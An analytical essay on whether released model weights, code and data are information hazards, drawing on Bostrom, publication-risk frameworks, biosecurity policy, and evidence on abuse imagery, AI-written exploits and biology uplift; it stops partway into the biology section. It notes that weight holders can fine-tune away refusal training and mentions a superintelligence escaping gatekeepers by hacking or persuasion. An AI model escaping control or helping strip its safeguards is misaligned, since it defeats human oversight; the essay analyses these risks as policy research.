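# Model weights and code as information hazards

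## Information hazards and the parts of a model release

A company or university that releases an AI language model usually publishes a paper and a weight file online. The paper explains how the developer built the model and how well it performs. The weight file contains the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a neural network outputs for a given input. People have to read and understand the paper to get anything from it, but to use the weight file they only need to load it into a suitable program and type a request.

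One example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which presents six language models in more than 130 pages of diagrams, formulas and test results. The weights of the largest model take up 758 GB, or about 379 billion numbers at two bytes each. The file contains no sentences, formulas or instructions, but a server that runs it can write software and work through mathematics problems.

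The difference matters because the information hazard, the main concept people use to think about dangerous publications, was developed for facts, designs and ideas that someone reads and then uses. But people can copy and run a weight file without understanding anything in it.

### Bostrom's definition and his six modes of transfer

The commonly used definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a "risk that arises from the dissemination or the ..." of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Because the definition includes potential dissemination, a file that has never left a company's servers can already be a hazard if it might leak.

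The definition excludes some harmful speech, such as a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe. Bostrom also excludes a dictator's order to invade, because the words cause harm as a command rather than as information. The paper only catalogues hazards. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard does not by itself mean that anyone should keep it secret.

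Bostrom distinguishes six modes in which information passes from one party to another, each with its own risk:

- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a deadly pathogen's genome or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, as when a debate about defending against viral attacks tips off an adversary that viruses are a promising weapon.
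- A template hazard lies in a working example that others can copy, possibly without knowing that they copy it, such as a bad role model.
- A signaling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender, as when a serious academic loses standing for working on a topic that attracts crackpots.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling, as when a vivid description of an event stirs up reactions that dry prose would leave dormant.

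One publication can involve several modes at once. In a paper on a new model, the tables of settings are specific data, and the news that the method works is an idea. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something works can make others more likely to try it and succeed. A press release about one alarming ability adds an attention hazard. In each case, the risk depends on a reader taking in the information.

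Template hazards are slightly different, since Bostrom allows that the copying can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. The category covers implicit information, such as that contained in a firm's processes or organization, which a competitor may imitate. Bostrom defines it only by saying that presenting a template "enables distinctive modes of information transfer and thereby creates risk", so most of its meaning has to come from the examples.

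A second classification sorts hazards by their effect into six groups: adversarial risks, risks to social organization and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems, and risks from development. These groups include the enemy hazard, where information makes an opponent stronger, and the spoiler hazard, as when someone hears the score of a match before watching the recording. The same hazard can be classified under both schemes. For example, a pathogen's genome in the hands of a hostile state is a data hazard by mode and an enemy hazard by effect.

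### What a release can contain

Developers can release much more than a paper and a weight file. An early attempt to sort the parts of a release came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divided them into three overlapping groups.

The first group is access to the model, meaning its weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine it. The second contains whatever helps outsiders analyze the model's risks: the training data, documentation of how the developer chose and collected it, information about the workers who rated the model's answers, and any test results. The third contains the components for replication, such as a technical paper on the training process, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training. Solaiman considered this third group a high risk for misuse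 because others can repurpose it. The groups overlap because many parts have more than one use. The original training data, for instance, belongs to the second group but is also needed to reproduce the model exactly.

Solaiman sorted the parts of a model release by their most straightforward use. For information hazards, it matters at least as much whether a part has its effect when a person reads it or when a machine runs it.

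| Part | What it is | Person or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of how the developer built and tested the model | A person reads it |
| Architecture | The plan of the network: how many layers, how wide, how they connect | Both: a person can read it as a table, and a machine runs it as code |
| Weights | The numbers that training has fixed | A machine loads and runs them |
| Inference code | The program that feeds an input through the weights and returns an output | A machine runs it |
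| Training code | The programs that set the weights | A machine runs it, and engineers read it to learn or change the method |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learns from | A machine processes it, though a person can read any single document |
| Agent software | The program that lets a model use tools and act over many steps | A machine runs it, and programmers can read it |

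*K2-Horizon* offers nearly everything in the table, which is more than most developers release. Its developers published 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training), 21.6 TB of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of its model alongside the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), but according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page, Moonshot has not disclosed which datasets it used for the first stage of training or how it collected them.

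### Weights and inference

*What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes weights as the numbers that set how strongly the artificial neurons in a network connect to one another. These numbers are learned in training rather than entered by a programmer. In the main stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The training program measures the error in the prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this throughout the training text, which was about 22 trillion tokens for four of the six K2-Horizon models. The weight file contains the resulting numbers.

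The size of the file depends on how many numbers, or parameters, it contains and how precisely the developer stores them. The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so each takes up about 4.5 bits, compared with 16 in the main K2-Horizon files. Rounding parameters so they take up fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, lets a model fit on smaller machines.

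Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The person who types a request doesn't need to know how the inference program processes it. The program splits the request into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has about 250,000 entries in the larger K2-Horizon models. It then picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the answer grows one token at a time.

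Hardware is a more serious obstacle. The smallest K2-Horizon model, at 2.2 GB, is meant for phones, and the next two sizes for consumer computers, but the largest needs a server with several graphics processors. Solaiman noted in 2023 that a person may be free to download a model and still be unable to run it. Renting computing power helps, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that users can run inference either on a local machine or through a cloud service.

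An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can use other models only by sending requests to a service that the developer controls. Many models move from one category to the other. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot first offered its newer flagship through its own applications and programming interface, then put the weights on Hugging Face in November 2026. Huawei announced software support for running the model on Huawei chips, so the company that supplies the inference software need not be the one that trained the model. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) in 2025.

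"Open-weight" means only that the weights are public. The training data and code may stay private, as Kimi K3's data did, without affecting how the model runs.

### Fine-tuning, training code and training data

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It adjusts the existing weights and produces a new weight file. Because the model is already trained, fine-tuning needs much less data. For its largest model, the K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage of training and 330 billion, about two percent as many, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from demonstrations of good answers. An outsider with a narrower purpose can use far less. NTIA gives the example of users who add text from a language or culture missing from the original data. It notes that such changes usually take much less technical knowledge and computing power than training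 a model from scratch, and that they can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones.

Fine-tuning requires more from a person than inference does, because they have to choose the data and settings and judge the result. But they don't need to know what the individual weights mean, and the program that changes the weights is often available too. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard for how complete an open release should be, calls for developers to publish any fine-tuning code along with the code that constructs the model, runs the training loop and saves the checkpoints.

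Full training code can be executed, but it is less useful than it may sound because its holder has no model until the training run is finished. For a large model, that run requires trillions of tokens and a great many processors. Much of the code's value therefore comes from reading it. Engineers at another laboratory can study how the K2 Team kept its training stable and apply the method to a different model, much as they would use a paper.

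Training data is the most mixed of the parts. No one will read 21.6 TB of it, but most of a language model's data is ordinary text. If one document in it explained how to make a nerve agent, that document would be a familiar kind of data hazard for whoever found it, with or without a model.

### Agent software

A language model by itself only returns text. Agent software is the program around it that turns some of that text into actions. The program gives the model a list of tools it can call, such as a web browser, a search engine or a folder of files. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is done or the program stops it. The same weights can therefore answer a question in one program and repair a software project in another.

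Developers need such software for training as well. The K2 Team trained its largest model by letting it act in simulated settings and rewarding the attempts that succeeded. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published tools for running agents at scale alongside Kimi K3, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, lists the AgentEnv package as part of the training infrastructure. Unlike weights, this software is ordinary source code, which a programmer can read line by line and someone who cannot program can still run.

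### Where the weights belong

Lists of the parts of a model release differ on where to put the weights. Solaiman places them under access to the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, gives them their own heading, alongside datasets and code. The OECD article puts them under data, with the training datasets, while also describing them as guiding how the model turns an input into a response.

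The OECD's two descriptions suggest different classifications. If weights are data, a dangerous weight file looks like a data hazard, as the pathogen's genome is. If their role in guiding a process matters more, the file seems closer either to a working example that others can copy, which suggests a template hazard, or to a tool, which has no obvious place among Bostrom's six modes. Program code raises the same difficulty, since a person can read it and a machine can run it. Whether weights and code are data hazards, template hazards or a separate kind of hazard affects how much of the reasoning about publishing papers still applies to releasing files that run.

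## Whether the older definitions require a person to understand the information

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard doesn't require a person to understand the information, so it doesn't exclude a weight file just because nobody understands the numbers in it. People who doubt that weight files can be information hazards often argue that the older typologies do require this. Their argument is more accurate for the frameworks that researchers later built for deciding what to publish, since these often depend on how much an attacker can understand.

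### The wording of Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's definition does not mention knowing, learning or understanding. It covers information that enables an agent to cause harm by using it, and also information that "may cause harm" without any agent.

Someone could reasonably take "information" in Bostrom's paper to mean something a person comes to know, although several of his examples don't fit that reading. The paper's subtitle, "A Typology of Potential Harms from Knowledge", supports it, as does his starting assumption that there are truths which humans sometimes manage to know.

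The clearest example of harm without understanding is photosensitive epilepsy, in which flickering lights or certain patterns trigger seizures. In 1997, an explosion with a strobe effect in a Japanese cartoon caused mild symptoms in 5 to 10 percent of viewers, though some of these cases may have been mass hysteria, and 685 children went to hospital by ambulance. Whether the children followed the plot made no difference. Bostrom also describes a study in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin before estimating the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate, so the number made their answers worse even though they understood it and it was obviously irrelevant.

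Role models, Bostrom's main example of a template hazard, work similarly. People can copy them without noticing, and he adds that long exposure to a bad one can do harm even when the person knows the role model is bad and would rather not be influenced.

All of these cases still involve a person, since the light has to reach someone's eyes and someone has to watch the role model. Where a person has to use information to build something, Bostrom does expect them to understand it. He says that the idea of a nuclear bomb is a hazard only when combined with other beliefs, such as those about the physics and technology needed to make one. The idea of using fission may be enough guidance, but only for "a suitably prepared developer".

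The footnote that excludes a dictator's order to invade does not extend to code, although a program is a list of instructions and could be called a command. In the footnote, Bostrom cites the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform an act rather than describe something. An order to invade causes harm because the dictator has authority and soldiers obey. A programmer who posts an attack program online hasn't ordered anyone to do anything, and if there is a command, it comes later, when someone runs the program. The harm from posting it depends on what the people who download it can now do, and the definition explicitly covers information that enables someone to cause harm.

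### Machines in Bostrom's typology

Bostrom devotes a section of his paper to computers and networks because, he argues, living beings are not the only things that process and spread information. He defines an information system hazard as the risk that some input, or some interaction between systems, makes a non-human information system behave badly. His examples include worms, viruses and denial-of-service attacks, in which a computer receives the harmful information. A worm can spread through a network whose users have never heard of it, so this part of his typology does not require a person to receive the information or understand it.

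He restricts the category to harms with an informational cause. Dropping a laptop on a hard floor isn't an information hazard, and neither is a flood or a sledgehammer attack, unless the damage then spreads through the system as information.

There are two main subtypes. An information infrastructure failure hazard is the risk that a system malfunctions, by accident or through an attack, and harms its users or others who depend on it. Corrupted software in the financial system would be an example. An information infrastructure misuse hazard is the risk that a system works as specified but provides useful infrastructure for a harmful purpose. Bostrom's example is a government database about citizens. Even if the government that builds it is trustworthy, a later one may not be. Company records of people's emails and search queries pose the same risk, because a twenty-first century Stalin could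 search them for incriminating remarks written before he came to power.

The official who searches such a database has to know what to look for, but not how the database works. A model that answers harmful requests is also working as specified, so this category might cover its weights. However, Bostrom's examples are systems that someone operates, rather than files that anyone can copy.

Bostrom then defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a threat that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any machinery it controls at the start. He imagines a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers and escapes by hacking or by persuading them. He contrasts this with a robot hazard, which comes largely from physical capabilities, such as an autonomous vehicle's ability to launch missiles on its own.

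Bostrom does not count artificial intelligence hazards or robot hazards as information system hazards, apart from special cases such as a virus infecting a robot's operating system. He grants that an AI is an information system in a sense, but points out that the human brain is one too. The risks that come from intelligence in general, or from a robot's equipment, are so varied that he doesn't think grouping them together would be illuminating. His summary table is inconsistent with this, since it lists the artificial intelligence hazard as a subtype of information system hazard and leaves out the robot hazard. The text is the better guide because it gives a reason for the classification, and that reason does not depend on whether anyone understands the program.

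Artificial intelligence can still enter Bostrom's typology like any other dangerous technology, as a development hazard, which is the risk that progress in a field of knowledge increases technological, organizational or economic capabilities, with bad consequences that don't depend on any particular existing rivalry. A technology that strengthens a specific enemy is an enemy hazard, but it is also a development hazard if a wide range of people, groups or states could abuse it.

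One of his examples is DNA synthesis, which uses machines to make DNA to order. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public when he wrote, and they were becoming more dangerous as the machines improved and became easier to obtain. Turning DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skill, but a machine can copy a sequence without its operator understanding what each part does.

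### Adapting the typology to machine learning

By 2019, machine learning researchers had begun to adapt these ideas to their own publications. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguished three kinds of information hazard by the sort of attacker each one helps:

- A product hazard is software that people can use directly for harm. It helps those with minimal technical ability, such as "script kiddies", who run hacking programs that they couldn't write themselves.
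- A data hazard is detailed information or output, which for them includes models, training data and code for harmful software. It helps attackers who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers.
- An attention hazard directs people to a dangerous possibility. It helps attackers who hadn't realized that a new technology could serve their purposes.

The product hazard has no equivalent among Bostrom's six modes, and it explicitly allows for use without understanding. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of websites that generate realistic photographs of people who don't exist. Such images had been possible for well over a year, but making them took technical skill. The websites let anyone produce one instantly, and the images were immediately useful for fake accounts because, unlike stolen photographs, they couldn't be traced with a reverse image search. By contrast,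 Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use much less likely.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, presented the same idea as a scale that runs from a mere idea through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more expertise others need to reproduce or use the work, so how much attackers must understand depends on how complete the release is. Hagendorff expected the understanding required to keep falling as more ready-made software and manuals appeared, a process he called "deskilling".

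*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) quotes Bostrom's definition in full and applies it to what a model tells people, such as private data, a correct guess about someone's health or advice on covering up a crime. The hazard is in the output, which a person usually reads and understands. This makes the model a source of information hazards, but it doesn't settle whether the model's weight file is one.

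### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for publication

Comprehension matters more when the question is whether to publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI initially withheld in February 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws so that others can fix them. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

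The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so Shevlane and Dafoe present it as only one input to a decision.

Two factors determine how much a publication helps attackers. The first is counterfactual possession, the chance that an attacker would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers or read it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this last possibility when deciding whether to publish, because if every group reasoned that someone else would soon publish the same thing, no group would hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

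The other factor is absorption and application capacity, or how far attackers can understand the published work and put it to use. This has three parts:

- Receptiveness is about whether potential attackers will notice the research and understand it, which depends partly on how much it discloses and how clearly.
- Sufficiency is about how much else they need. Some publications contain everything required to cause harm, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge.
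- Transferability is about whether attackers can turn defensive knowledge to their own ends, for example by using the design of a detection system to evade it.

The framework most clearly assumes a reader when it deals with receptiveness. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers will have "read and understood" the research, which is a sensible question to ask about a paper. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that illustrates this. In 2001 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacteria, but never carried out its planned large-scale release. The literature gave al-Qaeda a direction and some methods, but its members still had to read the articles, build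 a laboratory and make the methods work.

On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe list five factors:

- Counterfactual possession: whether defenders would have found the insight, or noticed the danger, without the publication.
- Absorption and application capacity: whether defenders can understand the work and use it.
- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defense because of the publication.
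- Availability of effective solutions: whether a small change can remove the weakness, whether detecting an attack is enough to stop it, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defense.
- Difficulty of spreading the solution: whether one organization can apply it centrally or many people have to act, and how willing they will be.

Software flaws tend to do well on the last two, since a company can often fix one within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

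Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than most software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which has no simple patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this conclusion on comparisons between fields rather than measurements, and they call the analysis preliminary.

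### The Goldilocks zone

Together, the two factors on the attackers' side imply that publication matters most to people of middling ability, because people with very little ability can't use the work and people with a great deal could have discovered it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

They present this with diagrams rather than formulas, but it is easy to write down. Let *U*(*c*) be the chance that an actor with capability *c* can use the knowledge once it is public, and *D*(*c*) the chance that the same actor would have discovered it and been able to use it anyway. The effect of publication on that actor is then roughly

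*U*(*c*) − *D*(*c*).

Both chances are close to zero at the bottom of the range and close to one at the top, so the difference between them is small at either end. It is largest where actors can apply the knowledge but not discover it.

The zone's shape depends on the kind of knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, so *D* is close to zero for nearly everyone and the zone extends upward to include very capable attackers. In the "script kiddie" case, the knowledge takes hardly any skill to apply, as with some exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). *U* is high even for people with little ability, so the zone extends downward to include them.

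The framework doesn't strictly require comprehension, as the script kiddie case shows. A person running exploit code has to know what it is for, but not why it works. Receptiveness matters much less in that case, and the hazard depends mostly on sufficiency.

Shevlane and Dafoe also note that a single AI publication can have several zones. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable actors who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable actors, because more capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to actors who can't afford to train the model, so for weights much of "capability" is money rather than understanding.

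### Dual-use research of concern

The official US definition of dangerous biological research covered more than knowledge from the start. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) defined dual-use research of concern as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy adapted this wording from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body. Its reviews focused on 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily.

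This definition does not require the person who misapplies a product to understand it. The 2024 version, as given in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, referred to misuse "with no, or only minor, modification", which is a test of how much someone would have to change the product rather than how much they would have to know about it.

Atanda and colleagues at RAND combine Bostrom's definition of an information hazard with the threshold for serious cases from the 2024 US policy. But their guidelines cover only information, not the "technologies, products, and equipment" that the US definition also covered. They warn that their procedure will probably not be enough for people dealing with hazards from laboratory research. If weights count as a technology rather than information, a biological model could fall outside guidelines like these while still meeting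 the US definition.

That definition is no longer in force, because the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies on July 20, 2026. The new policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible. Research meets this definition if it aims at one of these outcomes, produces one or runs a substantial risk of doing so, and if the consequences for society could be serious. The policy mentions "an information hazard" as one such consequence but doesn't define the term. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless a country, institution or individual of concern is involved. This is true even when the research designs new forms of biological agents. The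 policy does apply once researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous agent based on such a design. Its distinction between computer work and laboratory work does not depend on whether anyone understands the software.

Comprehension matters more in the measures for handling dangerous results. The 2012 policy let agencies change an experiment, require stricter safety measures or end its funding. They could also influence the content, timing and distribution of publications, ask researchers to remove details, or classify the work. Atanda and colleagues recommend allowing research in their intermediate risk group but omitting hazardous material, such as the methods or sensitive datasets, from the published results. Classification would protect both papers and files because it restricts access to them. Removing details from a paper helps only if attackers would struggle to work them out. People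 can still run a working program without its explanation.

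## How a weight file gives its holder an ability

To cause harm with a downloaded weight file, a person copies the file, loads it on hardware, states a request, receives an output and acts on that output. Any of these five steps can be a comprehension step, a point between release and harm at which someone must understand something for the harm to follow. Copying and loading require ordinary computer skills but no knowledge of the harmful subject. What the person must understand after that depends on whether they want an image, a way into someone's computer or a virus.

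### The user's part in inference

In mathematical notation, inference looks like this:

*y* = *f*(*x*; *w*)

A model's output can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *y* is the output, *x* is the request, *w* is the weights and *f* is the calculation that the architecture and inference code specify. The semicolon separates the request, which changes every time, from the weights, which stay the same. People who download an open-weight model get *w* from its developer and *f* from the developer or another software supplier, so they only have to supply *x*.

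The holder of *w* can use it without reading it, and reading it would be little use. If a model uses all of its weights for every token, each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion operations for a model with 70 billion weights. A server does this arithmetic in a fraction of a second. At one operation per second, a person working without a break would need more than 4,400 years to finish the first token, and the work would teach them nothing about the subject.

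The reader of a paper has to do what *f* does themselves. They must work out how the method applies to their own problem, fill in whatever the paper leaves out and carry out the method. Two people can therefore read the same paper and gain very different abilities. If they load the same weights and type the same request, they get outputs of about the same quality, although they may differ in what they can do with those outputs.

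The formula also covers modified models. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces *w* with a new set of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources. It leaves *w* alone and trains a small set of adjustments, Δ, so that the model computes *f*(*x*; *w* + Δ). The person who trains Δ needs suitable data and some skill, but can share the small file with people who have neither. They only need to load it with the original weights.

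### Copying and loading the file

To copy a weight file, a person has to know that it exists and where to find it. They also have to choose one. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. A user who chooses badly loses some time but can delete the file and try another.

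Every copy is exact, so the thousandth person to receive the file gets the same model as the first. Anyone who has the weights can pass them on indefinitely, and as Özcan and colleagues point out, the developer can't recall them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, lists what a developer can do while it controls access: update the safety filters, monitor use, withdraw a customer's access or shut the system down. None of these measures works on a copy running on someone else's machine.

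The size of the file determines what hardware the user needs. To get the size in bytes, multiply the number of weights by the number of bits for each and divide by eight. For a model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each:

70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller file takes about 47 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and the larger one takes a little over three hours. A desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory can hold the smaller version but not the larger. Inference also needs some memory for intermediate results. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually makes the model slightly worse.

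Loading a weight file takes more skill than copying it. The user has to install an inference program that supports the model and pick a version that fits in memory, which mostly means following instructions. People who can't manage this can use a copy that somebody else has set up, so one competent person can load the model for thousands of others.

Both steps require knowledge of computers, but not of virology or software security. A person would use the same skills to set up a recipe assistant.

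### Stating a request and judging the output

The user can make requests in ordinary language but has to know what they want well enough to describe it. A long project may need hundreds of requests, each depending on what happened after the last one. Many developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Özcan and colleagues note that people who hold the weights can get around this training, or remove it by fine-tuning, at little cost.

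Users often get less out of a model than it could give them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems to be solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices' understanding often limited the results, though far less than it would have without a model.

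Once the output arrives, the user has to tell whether it is any good. This matters because the program usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same request can give a different answer each time. If a single attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one percent chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A user can therefore make up for a mediocre model or a clumsy request by trying repeatedly, but only if they can tell which attempt worked. Anyone can check an image by looking at it, and a computer can often test software automatically. With a laboratory procedure, a novice may have to spend weeks following the advice before finding out that it was wrong.

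### Sexual imagery

For synthetic sexual imagery, the output is itself the harm. The user doesn't have to build anything from it, and sharing an image takes no expertise. In the UK, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are illegal no matter how someone made them or how realistic they look.

The most detailed figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based organization that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. About 65 percent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos made without AI.

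The increase continued in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year, up 40 percent from 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The totals in *Harm without limits* imply 4,586 images for 2025, which would make the increase 38 percent.

These numbers count what analysts found, so they may partly reflect how hard the analysts looked. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the IWF deals with. The totals also cover images from every kind of AI tool, including online services whose users never handle a weight file, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from downloadable weights.

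More direct evidence about files comes from the IWF. In December 2025, its analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. The IWF concludes that small add-on files, which work offline on ordinary computers, have moved production "from technical specialists to ordinary users", and that single applications now do what used to take several tools. It relied on what its analysts saw and what offenders wrote to one another, and did not test how skilled offenders were. But this evidence fits the way the files work, because whoever makes a custom model does the skilled part once and everyone who downloads it can skip that part.

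In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports that included imagery the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) includes images made with ordinary editing tools as well as AI in these figures, and not every image met the legal definition of abuse material.

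In this domain, a person needs to understand very little to use the file. They only have to know what they want to see, and they can tell at once whether they got it. In terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, even people with very little ability have a high chance of being able to use the release.

### Software attacks

An attack on software takes more than one model output, because the attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit for it, get the exploit to a computer with that flaw and then use the access. Language models have recently become much better at the first two steps.

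The best evidence on unskilled users comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that the company first gave only to selected organizations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find flaws that would let an outsider run commands on a computer over a network, left it running overnight, and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

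The engineers had to know that this kind of flaw exists and is worth asking for, but they didn't have to find the flaw or write the exploit. They were professional engineers at an AI company, so "no formal security training" doesn't mean they were unskilled. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many engineers tried this or how often it failed, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't give a success rate.

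In one experiment, Mythos Preview had to turn known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser into working exploits by itself. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this task, and attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

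Even two successes in several hundred attempts could be enough for an attacker who has a tool that recognizes them automatically. Such tools exist for the type of flaw that Anthropic mostly looked for, so the attacker doesn't need to be able to tell a real flaw from an imaginary one. When Anthropic's team used one to check 112 reports of Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6, every report turned out to be correct.

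Money can also take the place of skill. Anthropic searched the operating system OpenBSD with about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw the model found had been there for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from one another, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

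Anthropic's researchers also wrote agent software that let the model turn a flaw into an exploit without human involvement. Writing such software takes expertise that its users don't need. Many of the results therefore depended on people who understood the task but did not type the request.

The exploits in these tests worked against software that Anthropic was running itself, so nobody had to choose a victim, get past a company's other defenses or avoid the police. An unskilled attacker might fail at any of these steps, or might ask the model for help with them too.

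All of this evidence is about closed models. It will apply to weight files when open-weight models catch up, and James Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they are six months to a year behind. If that gap also holds for writing exploits, open-weight models should match the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. But the gap is an average across many abilities and may be a poor guide to a single one, and developers can deliberately leave an ability out of a model they plan to release.

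### Biology

In biology, a model's output is only advice. Someone still has to follow it with cells, chemicals and equipment, and what they make may not work even if the advice was right.

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with this knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory.

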